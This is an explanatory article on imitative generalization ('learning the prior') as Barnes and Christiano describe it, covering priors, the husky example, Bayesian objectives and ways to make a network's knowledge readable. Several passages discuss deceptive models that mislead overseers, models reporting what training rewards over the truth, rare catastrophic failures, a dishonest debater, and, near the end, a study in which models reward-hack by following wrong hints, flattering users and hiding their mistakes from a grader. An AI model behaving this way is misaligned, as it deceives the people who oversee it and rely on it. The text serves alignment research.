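# Imitative generalization ("learning the prior") as explained by Beth Barnes

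## What problem was imitative generalization meant to solve?

Imitative generalization is a proposal for training an AI system to answer questions whose answers people cannot check. People decide how what is learned from known data applies to the new questions, and the system learns only to imitate their judgments. In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, Beth Barnes (2021) described a simplified version of the scheme in Paul Christiano's *Learning the prior* (2020), leaving out amplification, which uses AI assistants to extend what a person can do. The post came out of her work with Christiano at OpenAI (Filan, 2021). She still called the scheme "more of a research proposal than an algorithm" because she saw serious open questions.

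People read the post mainly as an explanation of Christiano's idea. The Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah's weekly digest of research in the field, covered it in January 2021 and described the idea as a contrast between what people find plausible and what a neural network's prior allows. One reader commented that Christiano's original was still hard to follow after several readings, and that the scheme made sense only with Barnes's examples and diagrams. TYPE III AUDIO, a narration service, lists the post as a reading for the course Alignment 201, and BlueDot Impact released an audio version on its podcast. Barnes explained the idea again in an April 2021 interview with Filan, where she said of its various names that "none of them are good".

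### What known answers leave open

In ordinary supervised training, a developer collects a set D of questions with known answers and adjusts a model's parameters until its outputs match those answers. The developer then uses the model on a different set of questions, D′, for which nobody has supplied answers.

If D and D′ are random samples from the same pool, their examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). The developer can then hold back a random part of D and use the error rate on it as a fair estimate of the error rate on D′. When the pools differ (distribution shift), that estimate is much less reliable. For example, a classifier whose training pictures show huskies only on snow can score perfectly on held-back pictures taken on snow but fail on pictures taken on grass.

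What decides the outcome under distribution shift is the prior: how plausible each hypothesis was before the data came in. In Bayesian terms, belief in a hypothesis h after seeing D is proportional to its prior P(h) times its likelihood P(D | h), the probability that h gives to the observed answers. If two hypotheses fit D equally well, the likelihoods cancel:

P(h₁ | D) / P(h₂ | D) = P(h₁) / P(h₂)

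More data of the same kind leaves that ratio where it started, as long as both hypotheses keep fitting.

The tendencies of a neural network's training take the place of an explicit prior P(h), and Christiano calls the result a "somewhat strange prior". Depending on the details, training may produce the model whose weights have the smallest sum of squares, the one that gradient descent reaches most easily, or the one that best withstands dropout (randomly switching off units during training). None of these comes close to what a thoughtful person would believe after learning from D. The mismatch makes networks need more data than they should. It also lets them generalize in ways people would not endorse, which Christiano had come to see as a safety problem.

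### What an overseer needs to know

Barnes starts with the problem of supervising a model that knows more than its overseer. To judge a plan the model proposes, the overseer has to predict its consequences, some of which may depend on facts that only the model has learned. A plan could therefore look good to the overseer and still do serious harm, and a deceptive model could exploit this. Barnes argues that the overseer needs access to everything the model knows.

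She gave Filan two reasons why such access would be enough. People could ask the model directly whether it was deceiving them, and they could use for their own goals any knowledge that the model could use to advance a goal of its own. She was less sure that this much access is necessary, and hoped it is not. It also would not prevent accidents caused by the model's ignorance, such as a robot walking off a cliff because it has no concept of cliffs.

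The obvious way to reach this knowledge is to train the model to answer questions, but then someone has to judge which answers are right. Barnes granted that people can judge some answers they couldn't produce themselves. In reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that people rate highly, they only need to recognize a good answer. In amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling (in which AI assistants help people evaluate other models), they only need to recognize a good explanation of a good answer. Experiments can also settle some questions that nobody can answer today. Barnes still thought these approaches were unlikely to cover everything a model might learn from unsupervised training, which uses raw data without labelled answers.

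Barnes illustrates amplification and debate with the example of choosing a holiday. Under amplification, a person splits the question into smaller ones, such as what the flights cost and whether the passport is ready, and gives them to a model that has learned to imitate a person answering such questions. A second model learns to imitate the person and the first model working together, then becomes the assistant in the next round, and the process repeats. In a debate, two copies of a model each propose a destination and criticize the other's proposal. One points out that the passport will not arrive in time. The other replies that fast passport service costs less than the more expensive flight to the rival destination. A human judge can rule on that point without examining everything else.

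Both methods suit knowledge that can be broken into steps, but a network may have learned a good deal that cannot. In a debate about a physics problem, one side may favour an argument from conservation of energy only because such arguments worked on past problems, and the other side may claim the same for an argument from forces. In principle, the first side could claim a success rate for each half of the training data and let the other side challenge either claim. Barnes thinks this is hopeless in practice because an efficient model does not store how well each rule of thumb did on each example, so someone would have to go back through the data every time such a claim came up.

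She compares what remains to transduction, a standard machine learning set-up in which the learner receives labelled examples along with the specific unlabelled ones it must label. Here the labelled examples are the questions people can answer, the unlabelled ones are the questions they care about, and the two sets may differ in kind. A model that answers truthfully on the first set may not do so on the second. Barnes describes a natural way for this to happen, in which the model gives "human-like" answers everywhere, even where it has the information for better ones. As long as the labellers are right, the true answer is also the answer a person would give, so a truthful model and a human-like one get the same training score.

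Barnes explained to Filan that mistaken labels make the problem worse. On mislabeled questions, a model that predicts what the training process will reward scores better than an honest model of the world. Researchers later studied this difficulty under the name "eliciting latent knowledge".

### Why Christiano saw a danger in it

Christiano (2020) had raised the same difficulty in a different way in *Inaccessible Information*. He imagines a model that predicts what Alice will say next. Anyone can check the predictions against her words. The model may also represent her thoughts in detail, since that helps with the prediction, but nobody can check a report about those thoughts. He calls information accessible if people can check it, or if a model trained on checkable facts would also report it correctly, and calls the rest inaccessible.

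*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* gives a cleaner example. People who have machine learning but no Newtonian mechanics train a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions. The network accurately predicts positions many days ahead, but the people still don't know the laws of motion.

Rewarding the model for plausible reports about Alice's thoughts does not ensure that the reports are honest. The model can pass any such test by working out which answer its trainer will like most. Christiano expected this policy to score at least as well as honest reporting by the time models reached human level.

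That might only be a missed opportunity, but Christiano thinks it becomes dangerous if inaccessible facts confer a competitive advantage. He imagines a company that makes every decision by A/B test, trying two versions and keeping the one with the better numbers. It would use up whatever the tests fail to measure, including its customers' goodwill and the quality of its code. People who could steer their AI systems only by checkable measures would be in a similar position when competing with systems whose goals are easier to measure. They would also be at a disadvantage because they need access to one particular quantity, how well things are really going for them, while a rival system needs only some ambitious goal that happens to be accessible. Christiano offers the company example as an aid to intuition, and the size of the disadvantage remains a guess.

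His companion essay *Better priors as a safety problem*, with which the later commentary *Notes on Learning the Prior* opens its discussion, traces the trouble to the prior itself. The argument concerns universal priors, which are broad enough to take in every computable way of predicting. A prior P is universal if for every computable prior Q there is a constant c > 0 such that, for all data x,

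P(x) > c · Q(x), and therefore −log P(x) < −log Q(x) + log(1/c).

The left-hand side of the second inequality is P's total penalty for poor predictions. It can exceed Q's by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters once there is enough data. With limited data, that amount can be relatively large, and the best explanation of the data may be a program that contains a better prior and uses it to make predictions.

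Christiano's toy case is a programming language in which every character has to be written ten times. A program that needs 1,000 characters in a sensible language takes 10,000 in this one. But if an interpreter for the sensible language is 100 characters long before the repetition, it takes 1,000 characters to write, and the program then takes 1,000 more. The total is 2,000 characters, a fifth of what writing the program directly would take.

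An interpreter is harmless, but Christiano worries that the simplest good priors will be agents, programs that reason about the world in order to predict it well. Such an agent might generalize badly on exactly the questions people care about, or it might pursue an unrelated goal and predict well only while someone can check. He thought it unclear how serious either problem would be in practice. He had earlier looked for ways to cope with a wrong prior, but now preferred to give the system one so good that nothing inside it could do better. The inequality holds for universal priors. Christiano extends the argument to neural networks by analogy, saying only that he thinks the points apply equally well to them.

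### Two easy cases and a hard one

Christiano works up to the better prior through two simpler cases. In his example, D consists of forecasts from the last few years, and D′ (which he writes D*) consists of questions about the coming years that matter for planning. If both sets are small and human-level forecasts are good enough, machine learning isn't needed. A person can read all of D, learn from it, and forecast each question in D′.

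In the second case, D′ is large, but either D is still small enough to read or only a small part of it is relevant to each new question. The person forecasts only a random sample of D′, and a network learns to predict those forecasts and supplies the rest. The sampled and remaining questions come from the same pool, so the network works under i.i.d. conditions, while the person handles the risky step from past to future.

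A commenter, ESRogs, asked whether the strange prior had just moved back one stage. Christiano replied that one can draw as many i.i.d. samples from D′ as one wants, and that networks are fine in that regime. Daniel Kokotajlo objected that rare failures could still go unseen in training. Suppose people label N questions and the model then answers 10N more. A model that gives a catastrophic answer at random with probability 1/(10N) has about a 90% chance of getting through training without giving one, since (1 − 1/(10N))ᴺ is close to e^(−0.1), and about a 63% chance of giving at least one over the next 10N questions. Christiano conceded that sampling bounds only the average quality of the answers, and that failures too rare to appear in training need a separate remedy. But he answered that without the person's forecasts, one would not even have the knowledge to tell good behaviour from bad.

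Both cases depend on a person who has learned from D. Christiano then supposes that D has billions of examples, while the person has time to read only a few pages. At one second per example, a billion would take almost 32 years without sleep. Random sampling doesn't help, because it reduces the number of questions in D′ but not the size of D. Selecting the relevant part of D works only if that part is small, and it isn't small for a rule of thumb that depends a little on every example. The person could forecast without D, but would then lack everything that an ordinary network learns from it. Such a method would not be competitive, because developers who used it for safety would get much worse answers.

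Christiano proposes giving the person a few pages of readable background material, z in Barnes's notation, that summarize what can be learned from the data D. These pages contain some models for extrapolating trends, a few important assumptions, and estimates of a wide range of quantities. The person takes z as given and answers one question at a time. Nobody can write z directly because nobody has read D, so a search has to find it, and people have to be able to judge a candidate z without reading D.

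## How does the procedure work, step by step?

Barnes explains the search with the example of sorting photographs of dogs by breed. Her imagined labellers know what dogs are like in general but can't tell the breeds apart. They have no guidebook, only D, a set of correctly labelled photographs. Every husky in D stands on snow. In D′, a set of unlabelled photographs, some huskies stand on grass.

Two rules fit D equally well. The first is that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks a lot like a wolf. The second is that a photograph with many white pixels in its lower half shows a husky. Nothing in a neural network's training reliably favours the first rule. People favour it even if they have never heard of huskies, because they expect the name of a breed to depend on the dog, not the ground under it.

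In this example z is a set of written instructions for labelling every breed. Two models score it, and both give log probabilities. M_prior(z) estimates how plausible people find the instructions on their face. M_L(y|x,z) estimates how probable people consider label y for photograph x if they take z as given. The best instructions, z*, maximize

M_prior(z) + Σ_D M_L(y|x,z),

where the sum runs over all the labelled photographs in D.

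Barnes admits that nobody would label dogs this way in practice, since an employer could give the labellers a breed guide or let them study D. The procedure is meant for cases where no guide exists and the patterns are too many or too complicated for people to learn from a few examples.

### The four steps

Barnes's appendix sets out the training procedure for questions with yes-or-no answers, such as "Is this a husky?"

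1. People judge how plausible various candidates for z are. They also judge how plausible an answer y is to a question x, assuming z. Developers train M_prior on the first set of judgments and M_L on the second.
2. A search looks for the z with the highest total score. The models stand in for people here, so the search can cover all of D.
3. As the search reaches new kinds of z, people judge those too, and developers retrain both models on the new judgments.
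4. People receive z* and use it to answer questions from D′. A final model learns to imitate these answers and then handles the rest of D′.

In the fourth step, a labeller might see a husky on grass, read in z* that huskies are large, fluffy and wolf-like, and estimate how likely the dog is to be a husky. The labeller doesn't need to have seen D.

One reader asked why developers shouldn't skip the prior and likelihood and ask people directly what they believe after seeing the data. Barnes replied that people cannot form that belief when the dataset D is too large to read. They can supply the prior and likelihood one judgment at a time, and the machine does the long calculation that combines them.

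Every model in the procedure imitates people under i.i.d. conditions, because developers can always ask people about the same kinds of input that the model will receive. M_prior receives candidates from the search, M_L receives photographs from D together with the current z, and the final model receives photographs from D′ together with z*. Training M_L on D and then running it on D′ would reintroduce distribution shift. Christiano used a single model f for both sets, but trained it on questions from both. He added that f only has to be accurate for candidates close to the current one.

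The true labels in D affect only the score of z, and neither M_prior nor M_L learns to predict them. Charlie Steiner, commenting on Christiano's post, worried that f might store useful facts about the data that never appear in z. Christiano answered that this would not improve f's training score, since f is rewarded only for agreeing with people.

The third step has a precedent in work that Barnes cites. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained one model to predict which texts people prefer and a second to write texts the first would score highly. As the second model changed, its texts became less like the ones people had judged, so the researchers kept collecting new judgments. On one summarization task, labellers preferred the resulting model over one trained only on the initial judgments 71% of the time. On simpler tasks about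 writing style, the extra judgments made no difference.

The procedure assumes that the models can learn the human judgments from enough examples. Barnes notes that with weaker models, the answers on D′ would depend on a mixture of human and machine abilities.

### How much data it takes to override people

An example with invented numbers and natural logarithms shows how the two terms trade off. Suppose D has 100 photographs and people following either rule give each correct label a probability of 0.9. The log likelihood is then 100 × ln 0.9 = −10.5 for both rules. Suppose also that people give the wolf-like rule a prior of 10⁻² and the white-pixel rule a prior of 10⁻⁶.

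| Rule | Probability per correct label | Log prior | Log likelihood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf-like dog | 0.9 | −4.6 | −10.5 | −15.1 |
| White pixels | 0.9 | −13.8 | −10.5 | −24.4 |
| White pixels, better fit | 0.99 | −13.8 | −1.0 | −14.8 |

(Totals use unrounded figures.)

If the candidates fit D equally well, the human prior determines which one is chosen. But if the pixel rule gave each correct label a probability of 0.99, 97 photographs would be enough for it to score higher, even though people consider it 10,000 times less plausible. With a billion photographs, an advantage of about one part in a hundred million per label would be enough. The human prior therefore decides only between candidates that fit D almost equally well.

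A Bayesian would accept this, since better predictions are evidence for a rule. It becomes a problem when a candidate fits D for reasons that don't carry over to D′. Barnes gave Filan an extreme example, in which z just tells people to copy the output of a large neural network. They would get all the answers in D right but wouldn't know whether to trust the network on D′. The prior has to penalize such a z heavily.

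The size of the prior gap therefore matters, but it's hard to measure. Barnes thinks it's unreasonable to ask people for P(z) directly. She would instead ask them to compare two candidates, then fit M_prior to their choices. In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues found that people struggled to give consistent absolute scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful as absolute scores in synthetic tests.

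The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring candidate i to candidate j is 1/(1 + e^−(uᵢ − uⱼ)). This probability depends only on the difference between the scores uᵢ and uⱼ, so the data determine the scores only up to an added constant, as *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains. Adding the same constant to every candidate's prior score doesn't harm the search, but getting the scale wrong does, because the objective adds the prior to the likelihood. If the fitted prior scores were half their proper size, 49 photographs would be enough to put the pixel rule ahead.

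Such errors are likely when one candidate is much more plausible than the other. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would choose the pixel rule about once in 10,000 comparisons if it were 10,000 times less plausible, and about once in 100 if it were 100 times less plausible. A few dozen comparisons could not distinguish the two cases. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, make a similar point about training chatbots on human preferences. Almost everyone prefers an answer without a spelling mistake, and almost everyone prefers one without dangerous medical advice, so the choices don't show how much more the second matters. They asked labellers how much they would pay for the better answer. Labellers reported that this took 6–10% longer than choosing, and a model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices.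 Christiano suggests asking for the ratio Prior(Z)/Prior(Z′), which would also capture the size of the difference, if people can judge it.

### The match with Bayesian updating

If z is a single set of instructions, the objective is the logarithm of prior times likelihood, and z* is the most probable hypothesis after seeing D. But Barnes and Christiano intend z to be a whole distribution over hypotheses. In Christiano's example, z gives R0, the number of people an infected person infects, as "uniform between 2 and 3".

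For a distribution, a different term has to replace the log prior. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far z has moved from the prior p:

KL(z ‖ p) = Σ_h z(h) log [z(h) / p(h)].

It is zero when z equals p and grows as z puts more weight on hypotheses that p makes improbable. The Bayesian posterior is the z that maximizes

E_z[log P(D|h)] − KL(z ‖ p),

where E_z is the average over hypotheses h, weighted by z. *Variational Bayes and non-Bayesian Updating* (2024) describes this as a balance between staying close to the prior and staying close to the evidence. The proof, which *The Bayesian Learning Rule* (2021) gives in a similar form, is short. By Bayes' rule, P(D|h)p(h) = P(D)P(h|D), so the expression equals log P(D) − KL(z ‖ P(·|D)). The first term does not depend on z, and the second is zero only when z is the posterior.

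Barnes's appendix adds the KL term, but it has to be subtracted. If z puts all its weight on one hypothesis h, then KL(z ‖ p) = −log p(h), so subtracting it gives log p(h), the log prior used in the husky example. Adding it would reward implausible hypotheses. For example, if both rules fit equally well, the pixel rule would score 3.3 and the wolf-like rule −5.9.

The likelihood term also needs a correction. Bayes requires taking the log likelihood under each hypothesis and then averaging. In Christiano's description, however, a person gives one probability for each answer, which already reflects the uncertainty in z. Its logarithm is therefore the log of an average, not the average of the logs.

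This can matter a lot. Suppose a coin's probability of landing heads is 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, with a prior of one third on each, and D consists of twenty tosses with ten heads. Bayesian updating puts more than 99.99% of the weight on 0.5. Under the corrected objective, putting all the weight on 0.5 also scores better, at −13.9 − 1.1 = −15.0, than keeping the uniform prior, at −20.7.

If we score the averaged predictions instead, the uniform prior predicts heads with probability (0.1 + 0.5 + 0.9)/3 = 0.5 on every toss, so it scores −13.9 with no KL penalty. Moving all the weight to 0.5 gives the same predictions but adds a KL penalty of 1.1. No other z can do better, because 0.5 is the best constant prediction for ten heads in twenty tosses. The search would therefore return the uniform prior, unchanged by the tosses.

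The two answers agree about any single toss but not about other questions. If asked whether the next ten tosses will all be heads, someone with the Bayesian posterior would say about 0.1%, and someone with the uniform prior would say about 12%. A z that looks fine on D could mislead people on D′ in the same way. One remedy would be to have people answer under single hypotheses drawn at random from z, then average the logarithms.

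Morningstar, Alemi and Dillon (2020) show in *PAC^m-Bayes* that the log of the average can produce better predictions when none of the hypotheses is right. They fitted a single bell curve of fixed width to five samples from a distribution with two wider humps. The Bayesian predictions had a KL divergence of 9.6 bits from the truth, compared with 0.38 bits for their version of the averaged objective. Developers might prefer the log of the average for that reason, but they would no longer be approximating the Bayesian update that Barnes describes.

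### Can people supply the prior?

A commenter on Barnes's post objected that people are bad at assigning priors even to simple statements, and that this is the main reason they need science. Barnes replied that science is mostly collecting data and measuring likelihoods. Because infinitely many theories fit any set of data, scientists still rely on a prior when they choose the simple ones. She also argued that no better prior is available than an amplified human's. If amplified humans decided that a neural network's prior was better than their own, they could adopt it. This is a good reason to use the human prior, but it may still not be good enough.

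Statisticians have the same difficulty. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, writes that real problems never allow enough time to elicit a complete prior. The prior usually matters less as data accumulate, but this doesn't help with the two husky rules, because they fit D equally well.

The commenter also pointed out that z would contain many claims, and that nobody knows how to assign a prior to a large conjunction. Suppose z makes 1,000 independent claims. The log prior is −10.1 if each claim has a probability of 0.99, and −20.2 if each has a probability of 0.98. An error of one percentage point per claim therefore changes the score by more than the gap between the two husky rules. Real claims also depend on one another, so multiplying their probabilities isn't correct.

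Barnes answered that people only have to judge whether a change to z makes it more or less plausible, rather than calculate the prior. If the change replaces one claim, the ratio of the priors depends only on how plausible the old and new claims are, given the rest of z. This avoids the long multiplication, but whoever judges the change still needs to know what else in z bears on the claim. Barnes said she was unsure how much of an obstacle this would be.

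The same commenter proposed a simpler scheme in which an oracle is trained to predict the future and explain its reasoning, with rewards for correct predictions and penalties for explanations that sound fishy. Barnes replied that nothing would tie the explanations to the oracle's actual reasoning. An oracle could identify huskies by the snow in the picture but cite their pointed ears in its explanation. It would get full reward on D, then fail on huskies pictured on grass. In imitative generalization, z is scored on the predictions people make when they use it. A description of pointed ears scores well only if it helps people label the dogs in D, and people then use the same description on D′.

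### What i.i.d. training leaves open

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, shared Kokotajlo's worry about catastrophic answers too rare to show up in training. He wrote that training on samples from the deployment distribution makes behaviour correct in the limit, but with finite data it can still produce a deceptive model that misbehaves some of the time. Barnes claimed only that if people can check any output they choose, they no longer have to worry about a model that misleads them on every hard question, though it could still mislead them rarely or at random.

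Christiano aimed to reduce the difficulty to a robustness problem that some generalization of adversarial training could solve. Adversarial training means searching for inputs on which a model fails and training it on those. He added that the questions a deployed model receives will drift from its training questions in any case.

Researchers have since studied part of that problem. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied how to estimate the probability of outputs too rare to appear in random samples, and explained how training a model to lower such an estimate generalizes adversarial training. In small language models, searching for inputs that trigger the rare output worked better than extrapolating from the model's ordinary behaviour. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied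 probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ in models of one to four layers. Searches over inputs often found no trigger and returned an estimate of zero, while the strongest earlier alternative tended to overestimate.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that makes a model less safe, samples from the altered version, and reweights the results to fit the original. With 500 samples, it can estimate probabilities of harmful output near 10⁻⁴, whereas 500 ordinary samples would contain on average 0.05 harmful outputs. For a model trained on a million human answers, Kokotajlo's rate of 1/(10N) would be 10⁻⁷, and so far a probability that low can be estimated only in very small models. These methods also need a way to recognize a bad output, and z* would have to provide it on questions that people can't answer unaided.

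Ordinary errors also remain. One commenter observed that two networks with different architectures, trained on the same human labels, would still disagree on some inputs, so part of each network's own prior survives. Viktoria Malyasova asked Christiano whether an image classifier trained by his method would still be vulnerable to adversarial examples, images altered slightly to make a network misread them. He said it would. The method only trains a network to reproduce its overseer's judgments, and existing image classifiers trained to do this are also vulnerable.

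## Can people be given what a neural network has learned?

The search for z* can only find knowledge that z can hold. Instructions for labelling dogs are an easy case. In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, Barnes asks for a z that can hold everything a neural network could learn, that is easy to optimize, and that people can understand. A network's own weights meet the first two requirements, but people can't understand them. A page of English is understandable but holds far too little.

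### Text

Barnes sees three problems with text. One is length. Most of a long z would be irrelevant to any particular question, and a person could spend an impractical amount of time looking for the part they need. She hopes amplification or debate can help, with a trustworthy assistant reading all of z and picking out the relevant passages.

Text also has no gradient. For a network's weights, calculus shows which small change to each number would reduce the error. Words don't change by small amounts, so a search has to try one wording after another. Barnes suggests that labellers write down guesses about what each breed looks like, and that a model learn to produce similar guesses. Christiano similarly suggested that people propose new versions of z and a model learn to imitate their proposals. The search would then run over that model's internal codes (its latent space), where small steps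 are possible. His approach depends on imitating people's proposals being easy compared with the rest of the optimization, and on these codes being easier to search than neural networks. He found both assumptions quite plausible.

Barnes considers the third problem the biggest. Words may convey some kinds of knowledge very inefficiently. People learn dog breeds more easily from examples than from descriptions, and labellers who check for features they can name may do worse than people who recognize a breed without knowing how. Diagrams might help with dogs, because human vision is very good. It's much less clear what would help a person follow instructions about protein folding, in which a chain of amino acids takes its shape.

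The text z could also become unreadable during the search. Charlie Steiner raised this possibility with Christiano, who answered that z has to stay readable because its only purpose is to help a person make predictions. That's true when a real person uses z, but the search uses M_L, a model of a person. *BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) reports that when researchers search for the text most likely to draw a given answer from a language model, they consistently get "unintelligible strings of tokens". Gibberish might also raise M_L's score until people judged it and developers retrained M_L. *BayesPrompt* obtained readable text by treating the search as Bayesian inference over prompts.

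### A text too long to write down

Christiano let z grow into a library of facts and rules of thumb so that people could go beyond what they could work out from a few pages. He thought z might have to be many orders of magnitude larger than the model that uses it. A person reading 250 words a minute would take about 7,600 years to read a trillion words.

A second network, M_z, would produce parts of this library on request, so nobody would write the whole thing out. In the simplest version, M_z receives a number i and outputs the i-th word, but Christiano doubted that flat text would work. He preferred a tree, in which M_z describes a complicated object in terms of slightly simpler ones, and each of those in terms of simpler ones still, until it reaches something a person can read. M_z only has to do one step of unpacking at a time. If every object unpacks into ten others, twelve steps are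 enough to reach any of a trillion passages.

People would use the tree through a debate in which two models argue about what to predict for x, assuming everything in z is true, and cite small parts of z. For a photograph of a husky, one debater might cite a passage on wolf-like faces and the other a passage on malamutes, which look similar. The judge would read little besides those two passages.

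The model that predicts human judgments can't take all of M_z as input. Christiano therefore proposed giving both models a short code and searching for the best code. People couldn't read the code itself, only what M_z unpacks from it.

One reader asked Barnes why anyone needs z, since people using amplification or debate could look things up in D whenever they liked. Barnes replied that without z, whenever a question depends on patterns across the whole dataset, people could go through all of D again, refuse to trust the model's answer, or hope it is right. The first two make the system less capable, and the third makes it less safe. She thought debate alone would need "subtrees that are the size of your whole training dataset" at arbitrary points to match debate with z.

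As an invented example, if a million questions each required a pass through a billion examples, someone or something would have to read 10¹⁵ examples. A search that made a thousand passes to find z* would read 10¹², and nobody would have to go back to D afterwards. Christiano also told a commenter, jon_crescent, who had asked the same thing, that even with all of D at hand, amplification would still need a way of learning from it that is at least as good as ordinary machine learning.

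### How plausible is a library nobody has read?

A judge needs only a few passages of z to label one photograph, but the prior applies to all of z. Geoffrey Irving, Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger address this problem in *Learning the smooth prior* (2022). Irving starts by treating M_z as a generator of statements, so the prior probability of z is the probability that every statement M_z can produce is true.

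The log prior depends heavily on how the statements are related. A thousand independent claims, each with probability 0.99, have a log prior of −10.1, but if they were all rewordings of one claim, it would be −0.01.

It would help if each statement depended on only a few others, or if statements fell into separate groups. Irving gives an example in which neither holds. Suppose M_z turns points in a smooth latent space into sentences. One point gives "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf", and a distant one gives "Ripe tomatoes are usually red". Moving between them in small steps produces a long chain of sentences, each close in meaning to the one before. The sentences at the two ends are unrelated, but the chain has no natural place to split it into groups. Each sentence also has very many near neighbours that depend on it.

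Real sentence generators have produced similar but less tidy chains, sometimes with a sentence next to its negation. One such pair would make the probability of z zero, so M_z might have to attach a probability to each statement, which would make the calculation even harder.

Irving observes that people judge a book through arguments that each use only a few of its statements, and he wonders whether the probability of z could likewise be worked out from the probabilities of small groups of statements. In general it can't. When two fair coins are tossed, any two of the claims "the first coin shows heads", "the second coin shows heads" and "the two coins match" are true together with probability 1/4, and so are all three. If the last claim is instead "the two coins differ", any two are still true together with probability 1/4, but all three can't be true at once. With more coins, and a claim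 about whether the number of heads is even or odd, the same problem arises for larger groups.

A dishonest debater could exploit this by citing correct probabilities for every small group in support of a z that cannot be true. The other side can easily point out a contradiction among three claims, but if there are thousands, it might have to cite all of them, and no human judge could follow. Researchers could try to identify which patterns of dependence allow this trick. They would then need to keep those patterns out of M_z or show that a short rebuttal always exists.

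In a later comment, Irving wrote that he didn't see how people could receive statistical knowledge from a network without some simplifying assumption. He thought developers might still stay safe if the errors from that assumption are smaller than the available safety margins, or if the model can be restricted to acting on knowledge that people can interpret.

### Why z may have to resemble the weights

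Imitative generalization has to compete with ordinary training. Christiano wrote in 2020 that finding z* should be nearly as easy as fitting a network to D, but that it looked harder. Searching for z might be harder than ordinary training, as might training a model that takes z into account, and doing both at once could cause further problems. The results might also be disappointing, because a person who reads a few pages of background would do worse than one who had spent years practising on D. That is why he wanted the library. He was relatively optimistic about the training difficulties, since he thought researchers could usually solve concrete machine learning problems unless they were impossible.

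About a year later, in his exchange with jon_crescent, he was less hopeful about the library. He expected z* to be about as large as a trained network's weights, because the weights are already a condensed form of D and z only has to match what they contain. But he wrote that if z has to be competitive, it "has to look quite a lot like the weights of a neural network". He found this really hard and suspected that it might only restate the original problem.

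He had also become less optimistic about using M_z to compress a vast z. For now, he assumed that the person has plenty of time to study z, even if it is as large as the weights. If that worked, he expected it to be straightforward to extend the approach to people with limited time. Irving, too, thought that "Z-is-weights is a likely endpoint". On this view, developers still have to make something like a set of weights understandable to people, and the network's concepts may not match human ones.

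### A network with notes

Barnes had already described a form of z that fits this view. It consists of a neural network and written notes on what its parts do. The search adjusts the network's weights and the notes together, under the same objective as before.

One note might be "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears", and another might identify the final neuron as the husky detector. A person who accepts the notes can run the network on a new photograph and read the answer from the final neuron. If the intermediate neurons for a fluffy coat, pointed ears, a tail and paws are all active, the person has grounds for answering "husky" that don't depend on the final neuron, and can answer other questions about the picture.

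Barnes illustrates the advantage over plain text with the example of a blind person who has to label the photographs. Written instructions would have to explain how to calculate where the edges are, pixel by pixel, and build up from there. A network that already detects floppy ears and fluffy coats makes the task manageable, and the notes can be much shorter than those instructions. Developers can also train the network on D first, so that the search starts with useful detectors.

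But the notes may be false. A snow detector labeled "husky detector" predicts D perfectly, so Barnes relies on the prior to expose the mistake. A person who examines the connections might find that a high value in the snow detector is enough to activate the supposed husky detector, with no contribution from ears, tail or coat. People don't recognize dogs that way, so the person would give this z a low prior.

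The check works only if the note on the snow detector is correct. If the detector is mislabelled "white fluffy coat", the connections look sensible, and the person has to examine what feeds into it to find the mistake. The same problem can arise at every level down to the pixels. The blind labeller benefits from not examining the lower levels, but has to trust the notes on any part that nobody examines. Barnes acknowledges that it isn't clear what notes would let people understand a computation well enough to judge its plausibility or use everything it contains.

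Barnes compares this form of z with Microscope AI, an idea from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah in which developers train a network, study what it has learned, and use that knowledge themselves without using the network directly. She sees two safety benefits. Nobody deploys anything resembling an agent, and people inspect every piece of knowledge before they rely on it, so they won't unknowingly use a concept that generalizes badly. In Microscope AI, developers interpret the network after training it, whereas imitative generalization would search directly among things people can understand. Both require that a human-readable version of the network's knowledge exists.

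Barnes gave the OpenAI Microscope, a collection of visualizations of the important neurons and layers in several vision networks, as an example of what such a version might look like. The team that built it learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart. Barnes thought it was too early to say whether such tools could let people use everything a network has learned.

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents another method that questions models after training them. The researchers trained many language models to have chosen behaviours, then trained a single add-on that makes all of these models report what they learned. The add-on also worked on models that had acquired their behaviours in very different ways, and it achieved the best results so far on an existing auditing benchmark. But the researchers could train it only on behaviours they already knew about, so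 its reports on unknown behaviours depend on how it generalizes, a step that imitative generalization leaves to people.

### Searching for instructions in practice

The experiment closest to the scheme uses ordinary text. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (2026), Biddulph and Carroll studied reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Reinforcement learning (RL) stores such a strategy in the weights, where it is hard to read, so the researchers tested whether a search over written instructions would express it in plain English.

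They used a method from *GEPA* (2025). One language model attempts many training tasks under a system prompt, the instructions it receives before each task. A reward function scores the attempts. A second language model receives the tasks, answers and scores, then writes a better prompt, and the cycle repeats. GEPA keeps the best prompts for each problem as well as the best overall, which helps it avoid getting stuck on a prompt it can't improve.

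Biddulph and Carroll built three environments with exploitable rewards. In the first, half of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and models were rewarded for following it. In the second, simulated users described dubious beliefs, and the reward favoured agreeing with users who had trusted AI advice uncritically in the past. In the third, a model built chains of linked words and then criticized its own work. An automated grader read the criticism, so a model could score higher by not mentioning its mistakes.

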